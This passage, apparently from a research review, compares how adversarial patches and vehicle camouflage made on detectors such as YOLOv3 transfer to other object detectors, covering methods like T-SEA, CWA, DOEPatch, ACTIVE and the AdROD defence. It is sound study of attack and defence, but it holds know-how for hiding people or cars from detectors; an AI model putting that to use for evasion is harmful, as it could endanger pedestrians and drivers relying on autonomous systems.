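Much of the evidence on YOLOv3 comes from one patch per surrogate, so one unusually good or bad optimisation run could change all the transfer results for that surrogate. Bayer and colleagues reduced this risk by making ten patches on each of 28 real-time detectors. They trained the patches on INRIA and measured the fall in mAP on test images from INRIA and COCO, with every patch in the same position and at the same relative size. The oldest detector was YOLOv7, and the only ones outside the YOLO series were versions of RT-DETR, which uses a transformer.

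The best surrogates were the larger versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, which also resisted patches from other families better than most. The two smallest YOLOv8 models were poor surrogates, as were YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR. Larger models usually outperformed smaller ones of the same family, with exceptions such as the large YOLOv7-e6e. Results were similar on both sets of images.

In the older AdvPatch matrix, patterns trained on larger models within a family also transferred better. The YOLOv3 pattern lowered scores on other detectors by 16.6 points relative to the grey control, compared with 11.3 for the YOLOv3-tiny pattern. The gap was wider between YOLOv4 and YOLOv4-tiny, at 37.7 and 17.7 points respectively. However, size does not explain why the YOLOv3 pattern transferred less well than the YOLOv2 pattern, since YOLOv3 has the deeper network.

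Some detectors were more vulnerable to patches made on other detectors than to their own. Patches from nearly every other detector family lowered YOLO-NAS's mAP more than patches made on YOLO-NAS did. A weak white-box result can therefore mean that the optimisation had trouble finding a good patch, rather than that the detector is robust.

Bayer and colleagues also looked for visible differences between good and bad patches. They passed all 280 through an image classifier and plotted the features it extracted, so that similar patterns appeared close together. Patches from the same family tended to cluster. Those from RT-DETR and one of the small YOLOv8 models, which transferred badly, lay farther from the centre. That YOLOv8 model's patches had much the same overall distribution of red, green and blue values as the full set, so a simple difference in colour does not explain why they transferred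 badly.

Bayer and colleagues found in their controls that all 28 detectors were sensitive to mid-grey, the shade halfway between black and white. They suspect that the detectors have learned to treat it as background, because developers often use it to fill empty space around training images. A mid-grey patch might then do more than cover part of a person, in which case subtracting its effect would understate the effect of the adversarial pattern. The older detectors in the *T-SEA* comparison show little sign of this sensitivity. On YOLOv3, mAP was 76.22 with grey, 75.80 with noise and 74.89 with white.

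### The 2026 results

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* tests a matrix of detectors on both INRIA and COCO: YOLOv2 to YOLOv5, YOLOv3-tiny, YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN. Its method, TriPatch, lowers detection confidence, pushes boxes away from the person and interferes with the removal of duplicate boxes.

It is unclear whether the surrogates are in the rows or the columns of this matrix, because the columns are headed "Trained on" but the article's text describes them as targets. The text is more likely to be right. The patch trained on a detector should normally be the most effective one against it, and on INRIA this holds for five of the eight detectors if the columns are targets, but for only one if they are surrogates.

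On that reading, the YOLOv3 patch produced these mAP values:

| Target | INRIA | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (white-box) | 11.98 | 1.33 |
| YOLOv2 | 0.45 | 8.72 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 5.73 | 4.05 |
| YOLOv4 | 21.64 | 26.29 |
| YOLOv5 | 10.86 | 7.95 |
| YOLOv8 | 18.42 | 12.34 |
| YOLOv9 | 22.15 | 14.67 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.60 | 21.62 |

The black-box averages are 16.7 on INRIA and 13.7 on COCO. In the other direction, patches from the other seven detectors lowered YOLOv3's mAP to an average of 12.5 on INRIA and 6.4 on COCO. If the column heading is correct after all, these two pairs of averages should be swapped. Either way, the TriPatch results imply much stronger transfer from YOLOv3 than the AdvPatch average of 57.19 does.

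The choice of surrogate also mattered less than in the AdvPatch matrix. With the columns as targets, black-box averages on INRIA ranged from 13.2 for YOLOv4 to 19.5 for YOLOv2, and YOLOv3 ranked fifth of eight surrogates. In the AdvPatch matrix, the averages ranged from 26.75 to 61.83, and YOLOv2 was among the best surrogates.

The TriPatch figures warrant caution for three reasons. The matrix has no control patch, and larger patches were more effective in the study's own tests, so some of the drop in mAP could come from covering people. The text describes the attacks as generally stronger on INRIA, but most of the mAP values are lower on COCO. The AdvPatch baseline is also inconsistent with earlier work. TriPatch's comparison table lists an mAP of 39.41 for AdvPatch on Faster R-CNN, while *T-SEA* reports 8.62 for a patch made on that detector, even though the two studies give identical AdvPatch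 figures for YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* has a better control but uses only one surrogate, the medium-sized YOLOv10b. The optimiser moves the boundaries between the pattern's patches of colour without changing the palette. The targets were versions of YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, so the study has no results for YOLOv3 as a surrogate or a target.

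When the patterns digitally covered people's clothes, AP, on a scale from 0 to 1, was on average 0.37 lower than with unoptimised patterns in the same colours. YOLOv9e, a large model, lost only 0.18, while YOLOv10s lost 0.51 and YOLOv9s lost 0.50. Some of the smallest models lost less than larger ones. The study attributes this to differences in their AP on the unoptimised patterns, so a small loss does not necessarily mean that a detector is robust. The study also advises caution about transfer because all the patterns came from one surrogate.

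Results in the Voronoi study varied greatly with the test conditions. In an earlier experiment, where the patterns were pasted onto people as ordinary patches, optimisation lowered AP on YOLOv10b by only 0.02 to 0.06. When the patterns replaced the clothing, the drop was 0.32 to 0.43. The greater coverage probably contributed, but the two experiments also used different images and training, so the effect of area cannot be isolated.

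### Limits of a transfer matrix

We cannot tell from a matrix why a patch transfers, because any two detectors differ in many ways. Wu and colleagues came closer to isolating one cause by retraining some detectors from scratch. The retrained YOLOv3 had the same architecture as the original but different weights. Compared with a grey patch, the YOLOv3 patch lowered the original's AP by 47.8 points and the retrained version's by only 21.4.

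The YOLOv2 pattern lowered the retrained YOLOv3's score by 31.8 points, more than a patch made on another copy of YOLOv3 did. YOLOv3's behaviour evidently depends partly on its particular weights, and a matrix with only one set of weights per detector can't separate their effect from that of the architecture.

The average for a surrogate also depends on which targets the researchers chose. For a particular target, its own result is more informative than the average. Five of the seven black-box targets for YOLOv3 in the AdvPatch matrix belong to the YOLO series. The pattern lowered their scores by 18.7 points on average relative to grey, compared with 11.3 for the other two, Faster R-CNN and SSD. Removing YOLOv3-tiny alone would reduce the overall average drop from 16.6 to 14.4 points.

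Changing the photographs can alter the comparison between white-box and black-box results too. *T-SEA* reports a further test of an AdvPatch patch made on YOLOv5 with INRIA images:

| Test images | mAP on YOLOv5 | Mean mAP on the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 13.39 | 48.25 |
| People in COCO | 45.83 | 52.54 |
| Surveillance footage | 38.07 | 34.08 |

On INRIA, the patch was far more effective against its own detector than against the others. The difference was small on COCO, and on the surveillance footage the other detectors did slightly worse than YOLOv5. There is no grey-patch result for COCO or the surveillance footage, so the averages there could be lower partly because detectors are worse at finding partly covered people, as well as because the pattern transfers.

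## Experiments that change how the patch is trained

To find out why a patch transfers, researchers can keep the surrogate fixed and change how they train the patch. Most of these experiments start from the hypothesis that a patch overfits its surrogate, much as a neural network can overfit its training data.

An overfitted network makes few errors on its training set but many elsewhere, because it has learned details of the training examples that do not hold for new ones. *T-SEA* applies this idea to patches. Attackers train a patch much as developers train a detector, but they adjust the patch instead of the weights, and they feed in a detector as well as photographs. The detector is therefore part of the training data. A patch trained on one surrogate is fitted to only one example of a detector, so it may exploit peculiarities of that detector's weights.

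*T-SEA* bases the analogy on a standard result from learning theory:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[ (log c + log(1/σ)) / N ]

N is the number of training examples, c measures the complexity of what the training can produce, and the bound holds with probability 1 − σ. Quadrupling N halves the last term. For a patch, this suggests training on more photographs and detectors, or limiting the patch's complexity. But the bound assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same population. The detectors in a laboratory test are a small, hand-picked set, mostly from one family, so the bound gives a reason to use the method but does not predict how well a patch will transfer.

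### T-SEA's three changes

*T-SEA* keeps a single surrogate and adds random variation to each part of the training. First, it augments the photographs with slight crops, rotations, flips and colour shifts.

The second, ShakeDrop, varies the surrogate. Many networks contain residual blocks, which add the output of a few layers, F(z), to the block's own input, z. ShakeDrop multiplies the added part by a random factor:

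output = z + (β + α − βα) · F(z)

β is randomly 0 or 1, and α is a random number between 0 and 2. If β is 1, the factor is 1 and the block works normally. If β is 0, the factor is α, so an α of 0.4 leaves 40% of the layers' contribution. Each training step therefore runs a slightly different detector.

The third change, patch cutout, covers a random square of the patch with a plain shade before the patch is pasted onto the photograph. This prevents the patch from depending on any one area of its pattern.

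The study tested the changes separately and together with YOLOv5 as the surrogate:

| Training | mAP on YOLOv5 | Mean mAP on the other seven detectors |
|---|---|---|
| "Enhanced baseline" | 13.39 | 48.25 |
| With augmentation | 18.47 | 42.42 |
| With ShakeDrop | 12.54 | 39.40 |
| With patch cutout | 6.80 | 32.54 |
| With all three | 1.37 | 19.59 |

Augmentation made the patch weaker on YOLOv5 and stronger on the other detectors, as expected if it reduced overfitting. Cutout made the patch stronger on both YOLOv5 and the other detectors.

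The first row of the table is doubtful because the enhanced baseline's figures here are identical to those for plain AdvPatch, even though the enhanced baseline trains AdvPatch with a steadier learning-rate schedule and a different patch size. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, the two methods had very different black-box averages, 36.46 for AdvPatch and 16.59 for the enhanced baseline.

*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives another figure for the starting point. Chen also co-wrote *T-SEA*, so the two studies are not independent. The 2023 paper used the enhanced settings to train a patch on YOLOv5 and tested it on the same eight detectors. The patch left YOLOv5 at 7.98 and the other seven at an average of 40.12. If 40.12 is the right starting point, augmentation alone did not help and ShakeDrop alone made almost no difference,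 but Cutout and the full combination still improved transfer.

The YOLOv2 results also show that much of the improvement came from ordinary optimisation. T-SEA lowered the black-box average by 27.3 points compared with AdvPatch, but the enhanced baseline had already achieved 19.9 of those points. The new schedule stops the optimiser from slowing down too early when progress pauses, which fixes incomplete training, not overfitting. The new patch size may have helped the pattern survive shrinking. *T-SEA* gives no separate black-box results for the two adjustments. It is also inconsistent about patch size, recommending a smaller patch during training in the text but crediting a larger one in a figure caption.

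A test on surveillance footage provides better evidence of overfitting. Patches trained on YOLOv5 transferred better with T-SEA than with AdvPatch, although they were no stronger against YOLOv5 itself. YOLOv5's mAP was almost the same, at 38.07 with AdvPatch and 38.71 with T-SEA, but the average mAP of the other detectors fell from 34.08 to 19.91.

T-SEA also made the choice of optimiser less important. Across five optimisers, black-box averages for patches made on YOLOv5 ranged from 32.93 to 55.97 with AdvPatch and from 15.43 to 19.59 with T-SEA.

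### Why YOLOv3 gained less

T-SEA improved transfer from all eight surrogates, but by very different amounts:

| Surrogate | mAP on the surrogate | Mean mAP on the other seven | Fall in that mean from AdvPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 1.73 | 9.16 | 27.30 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.08 | 10.91 | 15.84 |
| YOLOv4 | 4.22 | 14.18 | 21.99 |
| SSD | 5.13 | 19.29 | 32.32 |
| YOLOv5 | 1.37 | 19.59 | 28.66 |
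| YOLOv3 | 5.76 | 40.28 | 16.91 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 4.11 | 42.35 | 13.55 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 0.51 | 47.93 | 13.90 |

With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, the average fell only from 57.19 to 40.28. *T-SEA* gives no reason for this. Proportionally, though, the gain was ordinary. Measured against a grey patch, the effect of the YOLOv3 pattern on other detectors doubled, from 16.6 to 33.5 points, and the effect of the YOLOv5 pattern also roughly doubled, from a larger starting value.

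SSD's patch also started weak, leaving other detectors at 51.61 mAP, but ended at 19.29, so a weak start cannot fully explain YOLOv3's smaller gain. The optimisation worked on YOLOv3 itself, where the T-SEA patch lowered mAP to 5.76, about the same as the SSD patch achieved on SSD. A lack of residual blocks for ShakeDrop to vary is not the reason either, because YOLOv3's backbone has many, while the original backbones of YOLOv2 and SSD have none and those two surrogates gained far more.

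The missing gain seems to be the part that came from better optimisation. Chen and colleagues also trained a patch on YOLOv3 with the enhanced settings, which had improved the YOLOv2 patch by almost 20 points. These settings made almost no difference to the YOLOv3 patch, which left the other seven detectors at an average of 56.91, compared with 57.19 for AdvPatch. T-SEA's three random variations would then account for nearly all of the 16.9 points it gained on YOLOv3, whereas they added 7.4 points on YOLOv2. This estimate combines single patches from two studies, so the exact split is uncertain.

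These results suggest that a YOLOv3 patch depends heavily on features particular to YOLOv3. The retraining experiment in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* supports this, since a patch made on the original YOLOv3 lost more than half its effect on a copy with new weights. ShakeDrop produces only variants of the same trained network, which probably share most of its peculiarities, so a separately trained detector should provide more variety.

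### Training on several surrogates

An ensemble attack optimises one patch on several detectors. In the simplest version, the attacker adds up their losses:

minimise over P:  Σ wᵢ · E[ Sᵢ( fᵢ( A(P, x, t) ) ) ]

This is the usual patch objective with one term for each surrogate fᵢ, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Each surrogate can have its own score function Sᵢ, so the attacker can combine detectors that have an objectness score with detectors that don't.

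Chen and colleagues compared this summed loss with their own method, the common weakness attack (CWA). Both used YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 as surrogates. The study's headline average of 9.85 for CWA includes these two white-box detectors, so the last column here averages only the six others:

| Training | mAP on YOLOv3 | mAP on YOLOv5 | Mean mAP on six black-box detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 only | 12.35 | 69.21 | 54.86 |
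| YOLOv5 only | 34.17 | 7.98 | 41.11 |
| Both, summed loss | 8.08 | 19.21 | 37.42 |
| Both, CWA | 2.32 | 2.06 | 12.40 |

Training the patch on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 together, with their losses summed, improved transfer by only 3.7 points over YOLOv5 alone and weakened the patch on YOLOv5 itself. T-SEA transferred as well using YOLOv3 alone, averaging 37.33 on the same six detectors. A second surrogate therefore helps little unless the optimiser can use it effectively.

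CWA searches for a patch that is close to every surrogate's best patch, in a region where small changes to the patch hardly alter the loss. A detector's loss rises by roughly ½h(x − p)² near its own best patch p, where x is the actual patch and h is the curvature of the loss. If x is 2 units from p, the loss rises by 6 when h is 3, but by only 1 when h is 0.5. An unseen detector's best patch will differ from those of the surrogates, so a flatter loss and a smaller distance should both help the patch transfer to it.

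CWA first moves the patch slightly in the direction that weakens the attack, to favour flat regions. From there, it updates the patch on each surrogate in turn before taking a larger step towards the result. Chen and colleagues show mathematically that these successive updates favour patches on which the surrogates' gradients point in similar directions. Their argument relies on approximations, including an assumption that flatness and distance are uncorrelated.

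The surrogates were the same, so the 25-point improvement over the summed loss came from the optimisation. The experiment on detectors does not separate the effects of flatness and gradient alignment. In the same study's tests on image classifiers, optimising for flatness helped against all kinds of targets, while aligning gradients helped most when the target resembled one of the surrogates.

Overfitting to one detector cannot fully explain the detection results, because the CWA patch was also stronger on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 than patches trained on either detector alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that CWA also improves transfer between photographs. This is plausible because they trained the patches on one set of images and tested them on another, but more thorough optimisation could produce the same result.

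### Weighting the surrogates

Summing losses can let one surrogate dominate. Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, adjusted the weights during training to give more influence to whichever detector the patch was failing to fool:

min over P, max over w:  Σ wᵢLᵢ − (γ/2) · Σ(wᵢ − 1/K)²

Lᵢ is the attack loss on detector i, K is the number of detectors, and a larger γ keeps the weights closer to equal. With two losses of 0.8 and 0.2 and γ = 1, the inner maximisation gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With γ = 10, the weights are 0.53 and 0.47, so the method is close to a plain average.

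Their results for two detectors that were never surrogates show how much the membership of the ensemble matters:

| Surrogates | AP on YOLOv4 | AP on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random-noise patch) | 91.67 | 83.37 |
| YOLOv2 | 49.49 | 73.83 |
| YOLOv3 | 84.97 | 85.82 |
| Faster R-CNN with VGG16 | 86.61 | 78.16 |
| YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 | 44.05 | 71.98 |
| YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN with VGG16 | 74.23 | 73.48 |
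| All three | 70.85 | 74.95 |

YOLOv3 was again a weak surrogate, and a patch trained on it was less effective against Faster R-CNN than random noise. Training on both YOLOv3 and the VGG16 version of Faster R-CNN gave better transfer than training on either alone. But adding that version of Faster R-CNN to YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 weakened the attack on YOLOv4, raising its AP from 44.05 to 70.85, and did not improve the attack on the other version of Faster R-CNN. Transfer therefore depends on more than the number of surrogates.

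Tan and colleagues found a likely reason when they compared their changing weights with fixed ones. With equal weights on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, the patch lowered Faster R-CNN's AP to 50.29 but left YOLOv3's at 82.66, close to the result for noise. With 95% of the weight on YOLOv3, AP was 76.45 on Faster R-CNN and 40.25 on YOLOv3. None of the five fixed settings worked well on both. The patch trained with changing weights lowered AP to 47.10 on Faster R-CNN and 45.09 on YOLOv3, and it also transferred better to YOLOv2. For YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, which are more similar, equal weights worked almost as well as changing ones.

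*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, which uses nearly the opposite weighting rule to DOEPatch. AdvAD trains on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and updates the weight on each detector's loss by gradient descent. The derivative of the weighted sum of losses with respect to a detector's weight is that detector's loss, so each update takes the most weight away from the detector with the largest loss, whereas DOEPatch gives that detector more weight.

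The weighting made very little difference in AdvAD. Without it, mAP was 0.29 points higher on YOLOv5, 0.39 higher on Faster R-CNN and 0.10 higher on SSD, the only black-box target. Such small differences could easily arise by chance between training runs. The choice of surrogates mattered more. A patch made on YOLOv5 and SSD left SSD with an mAP of 21.00, but adding Faster R-CNN as a third surrogate raised this to 30.65. As in DOEPatch, optimizing the patch against one surrogate seems to make it less effective against others.

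### Choosing surrogates by gradient similarity

One way to measure this competition is gradient cosine similarity. For the same image and a comparable loss, each detector's gradient is a list of numbers describing how its score would respond to a change in each part of the pattern. The similarity of two gradients g_a and g_b is

S = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out the lengths. S is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Suppose that a pattern has only two pixels, with gradients (3, 4) on one detector and (3, −4) on another. Both have length 5, so

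S = (3 × 3 + 4 × (−4)) / (5 × 5) = −7/25 = −0.28

Adding them gives (6, 0). The optimiser changes the first pixel and leaves the second unchanged, even though the second has more influence on both detectors.

In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this measure to choose surrogates for adversarial camouflage on simulated cars. They started with the least similar pair in a pool of detectors, then repeatedly added the detector that was least similar to its closest match among those already chosen. This procedure selected YOLOv3 and three more recent detectors: ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet.

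Attacks trained on pairs of dissimilar surrogates transferred much better than those trained on Faster R-CNN and the closely related Cascade R-CNN. Results improved as the ensemble grew from two surrogates to four, but a fifth added little, which the study attributes to overlap between its gradients and those of the first four. Because the gradients of dissimilar surrogates can conflict, the method divides the car's surface into small regions and aligns the gradients in each. Two detectors' gradients may conflict on a door but agree on the roof, and a single correction for the whole car would ignore that difference. The success rate on black-box convolutional detectors was 82.08% with the full method and 70.95% without the division.

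However, when the researchers used a single surrogate, patches trained on Swin-T transferred to convolutional detectors better than patches trained on YOLOv3, which they attribute to Swin-T's greater similarity to those targets. The two findings are compatible if a good ensemble consists of detectors that differ from each other but together resemble many targets. The selection procedure tends to produce such an ensemble, because any detector left in the pool is usually fairly similar to one already chosen. The results may be optimistic because the study used those remaining detectors as its black-box targets, whereas an attacker facing an unknown system could not calculate its gradients or know whether the pool contained anything like it.

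The study also provides two tests of the overfitting hypothesis. Its method randomly hides parts of the texture during training, as patch cutout does, and removing this step lowered success by 6 to 7 points on both surrogates and black-box detectors. The method also disturbs the detectors' intermediate features, which Liu, Wang and colleagues say prevents overfitting to the detectors' output layers. Removing this part lowered success by 18.9 points on the surrogates, but by 13.3 and 15.1 points on the two groups of black-box detectors. Both components strengthened the attack in general, and neither particularly benefited transfer.

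### Shared training data

All these methods change the attack but not the detectors' training data. Staff and colleagues (2021) examined that data and found that attacks transferred better between detectors that shared more of it.

This supports an explanation based on what the detectors have learned. Two networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcuts, such as relying on a texture or background that often appears with people, and a pattern that disrupts the shortcut in one may disrupt it in the other. But shared data alone is not enough to explain transfer, because the YOLOv3 and YOLOv2 patches in the DOEPatch study transferred very differently to the same COCO-trained detectors.

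### A defence that varies the detector

If patches transfer because detectors share weaknesses, a defender could try to make detectors that share fewer of them. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents such a defence for autonomous driving, built mainly on a small YOLO model. A second network, called a HyperNetwork, turns random noise into small adjustments to the detector's weights. The system generates ten altered detectors for each video frame, using noise that the attacker cannot know in advance.

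Each altered detector also receives the image with the pixels shuffled inside small blocks. The noise that sets the detector's weights determines the order of the shuffle, and the detector is trained to work with that order. The ten detectors use different shuffles, so they are unlikely to all receive a patch in the same form.

The study tested each component against a patch on stop signs in COCO photographs. The attack succeeded if the system missed the sign, misclassified it or placed its box badly:

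| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 72.8% |
| Ten detectors with different weights | 61.3% |
| Ten detectors with different pixel shuffles | 49.8% |
| Both kinds of variation | 19.5% |

Different weights alone gave little protection. The adjustments are small additions to one pretrained detector, so the ten versions probably keep most of its learned features. Retraining YOLOv3 from scratch had reduced transfer much more. Pixel shuffling forces the detectors to process the patch differently even though they have the same architecture and training photographs. This suggests that transfer depends more on shared image features than on a shared architecture.

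The full system also uses disagreement between the detectors. A patch that hides a sign from some of them makes their objectness scores vary widely, so the system keeps uncertain boxes where the variation is greatest. Its mAP on ordinary photographs was 0.541, compared with 0.562 for the undefended detector. Running all ten detectors continuously takes about 13 times as long as running one, so the researchers added a mode that starts them only after a tracked object suddenly disappears.

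Wu, Guo and colleagues then tested attackers who knew how the defence worked. These attackers trained each patch on the undefended detector together with either 2 or 10 generated detectors, and averaged the losses:

| What the attacker had | Success on undefended detector (2 / 10) | Success on AdROD (2 / 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Some previously generated weights | 62.5% / 32.6% | 24.1% / 18.4% |
| The HyperNetwork | 62.1% / 22.2% | 25.7% / 15.3% |
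| Both | 62.8% / 23.4% | 24.5% / 16.9% |

An attacker with access only to the undefended detector succeeded against AdROD in 19.5% of images. Training the patch on two generated detectors raised this rate slightly, but training it on ten weakened the attack in every case.

The simple overfitting account predicts the opposite, because ten detectors are a larger sample of the possible targets than two. But the patches trained on ten also did badly on the undefended detector, which was one of the surrogates, so they had not overfitted to the ensemble. The optimiser had failed to find a pattern that worked well on all ten, either because no such pattern existed or because averaging the losses was a poor way to find it. The averaged loss resembles the summed loss that CWA outperformed by 25 points with the same two surrogates, so AdROD's resistance to larger ensembles may partly reflect a weak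 attack.

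## Simulated scenes and physical objects

In most digital tests, software pastes a flat pattern onto a photograph. When a camera photographs a printed pattern, the pattern's colours and sharpness in the image depend on the lighting, the lens and the rest of the scene. Building and photographing many test objects is slow and expensive, so researchers often start with a simulator. The main vehicle studies use CARLA, a driving simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine. It places a three-dimensional car in a virtual town and computes what a camera at a chosen position would see.

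### What a rendered scene adds

A flat patch on a car looks half as wide when it is turned 60° away from the camera, and it is hidden from a camera on the far side of the car. Adversarial camouflage avoids this problem by covering the car's whole surface. Distance also removes detail, because a car twice as far away fills a quarter as many pixels.

Lighting changes the colours. The renderer in *ACTIVE*, the vehicle camouflage by Suryanto and colleagues, reduces its effect to two numbers for each pixel and colour channel:

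colour in the image = m · η + a

Here η is the colour of the texture, m is the share of it that reaches the camera, and a is light that does not depend on the texture, such as a reflection of the sky. Suppose two neighbouring points on the texture have brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.2. In even light, with m = 0.5 and a = 0.1, the camera records 0.5 and 0.2. Under a strong reflection, with m = 0.1 and a = 0.8, it records 0.88 and 0.82, so the pattern almost disappears.

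A neural network estimates m and a from an image of the same car in plain grey. The game engine provides no gradients, but the formula does, because the image colour changes by m for each unit change in the texture. Two older methods, CAMOU and ER, worked without gradients from the simulator. CAMOU trained a network to imitate the simulator and the detector, while ER used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines patterns. In the *ACTIVE* comparison, YOLOv3's AP for cars was 59.20 with CAMOU and 58.02 with ER, only slightly below the 60.26 with an ordinary camouflage pattern.

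Distance and obstruction make an ordinary car harder to detect too, so tests that vary them need an uncamouflaged car as a control. In *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) counted an image as a success if the detector produced no box with a confidence of 0.5 or more. An uncamouflaged car met this criterion in 2.92% of images at 40 metres and 15.14% at 50. When most of the car was hidden, the detector missed the ordinary version in 82% to 89% of images, so the camouflage's 100% success there is little evidence of its effect. The unobstructed tests are much more informative, because at distances up to 20 metres the detector missed the ordinary car in less than 2% of images and the camouflaged one in at least 98%.

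### How ACTIVE makes its texture

*ACTIVE* optimises a small square texture against YOLOv3 and repeats it across the car. Software projects the square from three perpendicular directions, and each point on the car takes its colour from the direction it faces most directly. The projected texture also fits other vehicles, whereas some other methods optimise a flat map of one car's surface that fits only that car.

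The loss penalises the highest product of objectness and class confidence, for any class, among the boxes that closely overlap the car. The penalty rises steeply with that product, from 0.11 at 0.1 to 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.3 at 0.9, so confident detections have the most influence on the optimisation. Two further terms favour smooth textures and colours similar to the background.

The choice of loss affected YOLOv3's AP much less than the way the texture was projected and varied during training. Suryanto and colleagues compared their new loss with the one from their group's earlier method, *DTA* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The earlier loss was designed to lower only the confidence in the target object. Without the three-way projection or random changes in scale, position, brightness and contrast, AP was 60.13 with the new loss and 60.48 with the old. With both additions, AP fell to 22.48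 and 24.66, respectively.

### Results against a random texture

The first test set shows a simulated Audi from all sides, at several distances and camera heights. The second uses five other cars and different scenes. In both, YOLOv3 is the surrogate and the remaining detectors are black boxes. The last column divides the fall caused by a random texture by the full fall:

| Detector | Normal car | Random texture | ACTIVE | Share of the fall from a random texture |
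|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First test set* | | | | |
| YOLOv3 | 90.67 | 70.01 | 19.52 | 29% |
| SSD | 92.20 | 79.01 | 33.56 | 22% |
| Faster R-CNN | 87.84 | 74.41 | 41.70 | 29% |
| Mask R-CNN | 94.30 | 69.09 | 45.08 | 51% |
| *Second test set* | | | | |
| YOLOv3 | 85.98 | 66.93 | 22.55 | 30% |
| YOLOv7 | 92.54 | 85.65 | 41.55 | 14% |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 83.20 | 69.59 | 30.38 | 26% |
| Sparse R-CNN | 82.55 | 70.43 | 42.00 | 30% |
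| Deformable DETR | 83.83 | 47.77 | 14.69 | 52% |
| Pyramid Vision Transformer | 88.59 | 78.42 | 51.54 | 27% |

The optimised pattern transferred to every detector. It lowered AP by 50.5 points more than the random texture did on YOLOv3, and by 32.7 points more on Faster R-CNN. About two-thirds of its effect carried over to Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, compared with only a sixth for the YOLOv3 pattern in the AdvPatch matrix. But a better method may not be the reason the camouflage transferred better, because it covers a whole car, while a patch covers only part of a person.

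Deformable DETR, a variant of DETR, ended with the lowest AP in the table. Suryanto and colleagues found this surprising because transformer-based models are generally thought to resist attacks made on convolutional networks. However, a random texture alone caused more than half of the drop. Optimising the pattern lowered AP by a further 33.1 points on Deformable DETR and 44.1 on YOLOv7, although YOLOv7 still ended with a much higher AP. As a share of the AP that remained with the random texture, the further drop was larger on Deformable DETR (69%) than on YOLOv7 (51%).

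The ordinary camouflage pattern is a stronger control. It lowered AP to 58.71 on Faster R-CNN and 69.62 on YOLOv7, and AP with the optimised texture was 17.0 and 28.1 points lower, respectively. Part of *ACTIVE*'s effect is probably due to having a busy pattern at all, since any such pattern makes a car look less like the cars in a detector's training photographs.

Training used a single distance and camera height, but the tests varied both. The texture's performance stayed fairly stable as the distance changed but depended more on camera height. The texture also worked on a simulated truck and bus, and it lowered the accuracy of segmentation models.

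### How the renderer changes the ranking

*FCA* also used YOLOv3 to make its earlier texture, which covered a whole car. It drew the car with a neural renderer and pasted it onto a background from CARLA. *DTA* explains that a car drawn separately from its surroundings lacks the correct shadows and reflections, and in its example the windscreen is not transparent.

Suryanto and colleagues tested FCA both in its own renderer and in the full simulator. YOLOv3's AP was 52.05 in FCA's renderer and 92.28 in the simulator, close to the 99.57 for a normal car. Reflections on the metallic bodywork hid much of the texture, as in the example with m = 0.1. With *ACTIVE*, AP rose only from 1.28 in its own renderer to 7.29 in the simulator. In the larger test with varied viewpoints, FCA left AP at 76.92, making it a weaker attack than the random texture.

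This comparison used a simulator that *ACTIVE*'s renderer had learned to imitate, which may have favoured *ACTIVE*. Two later studies by other groups tested both textures again. One is by Li and colleagues. The other, by Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CNCA*, used the textures that the earlier researchers had published. The results for YOLOv3, with every AP on a scale of 100, were:

| Study | Normal car | Random texture or noise | FCA | ACTIVE |
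|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suryanto and colleagues | 90.67 | 70.01 | 76.92 | 19.52 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 71.2 | 64.2 | 58.1 | 47.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 89.8 | 67.2 | 26.5 | 49.7 |

FCA's good results depend heavily on its original renderer. When Li and colleagues used that renderer for FCA and applied *ACTIVE* by projecting a repeated texture, FCA beat *ACTIVE* on six of nine detectors. Suryanto and colleagues, however, had found *ACTIVE* far more effective on all four detectors they tested. Lyu and colleagues put both textures on the same simulated car, and *ACTIVE* did better on all six of their detectors.

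The re-tests also found a much smaller effect for *ACTIVE*. Compared with a random texture, it lowered YOLOv3's AP by 50.5 points in the original study, 16.9 in Lyu and colleagues' study and 17.5 in Li and colleagues'. Neither re-test is an exact replication. Lyu and colleagues included fog and low sun, which would explain why YOLOv3's AP was only 71.2 even on the normal car, and Li and colleagues' projection may have distorted the texture. Suryanto and colleagues used a re-implementation of YOLOv3, so the weights may also have differed between studies. A patch made for YOLOv3 can lose much of its effect on a retrained copy.

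In Lyu and colleagues' test, *ACTIVE* lowered AP on the five black-box detectors by an average of 17.5 points relative to a random texture, slightly more than on YOLOv3, its surrogate. The texture still transferred, but it had lost the advantage on YOLOv3 that it had in the original study. This result would also be consistent with the two studies using different YOLOv3 weights.

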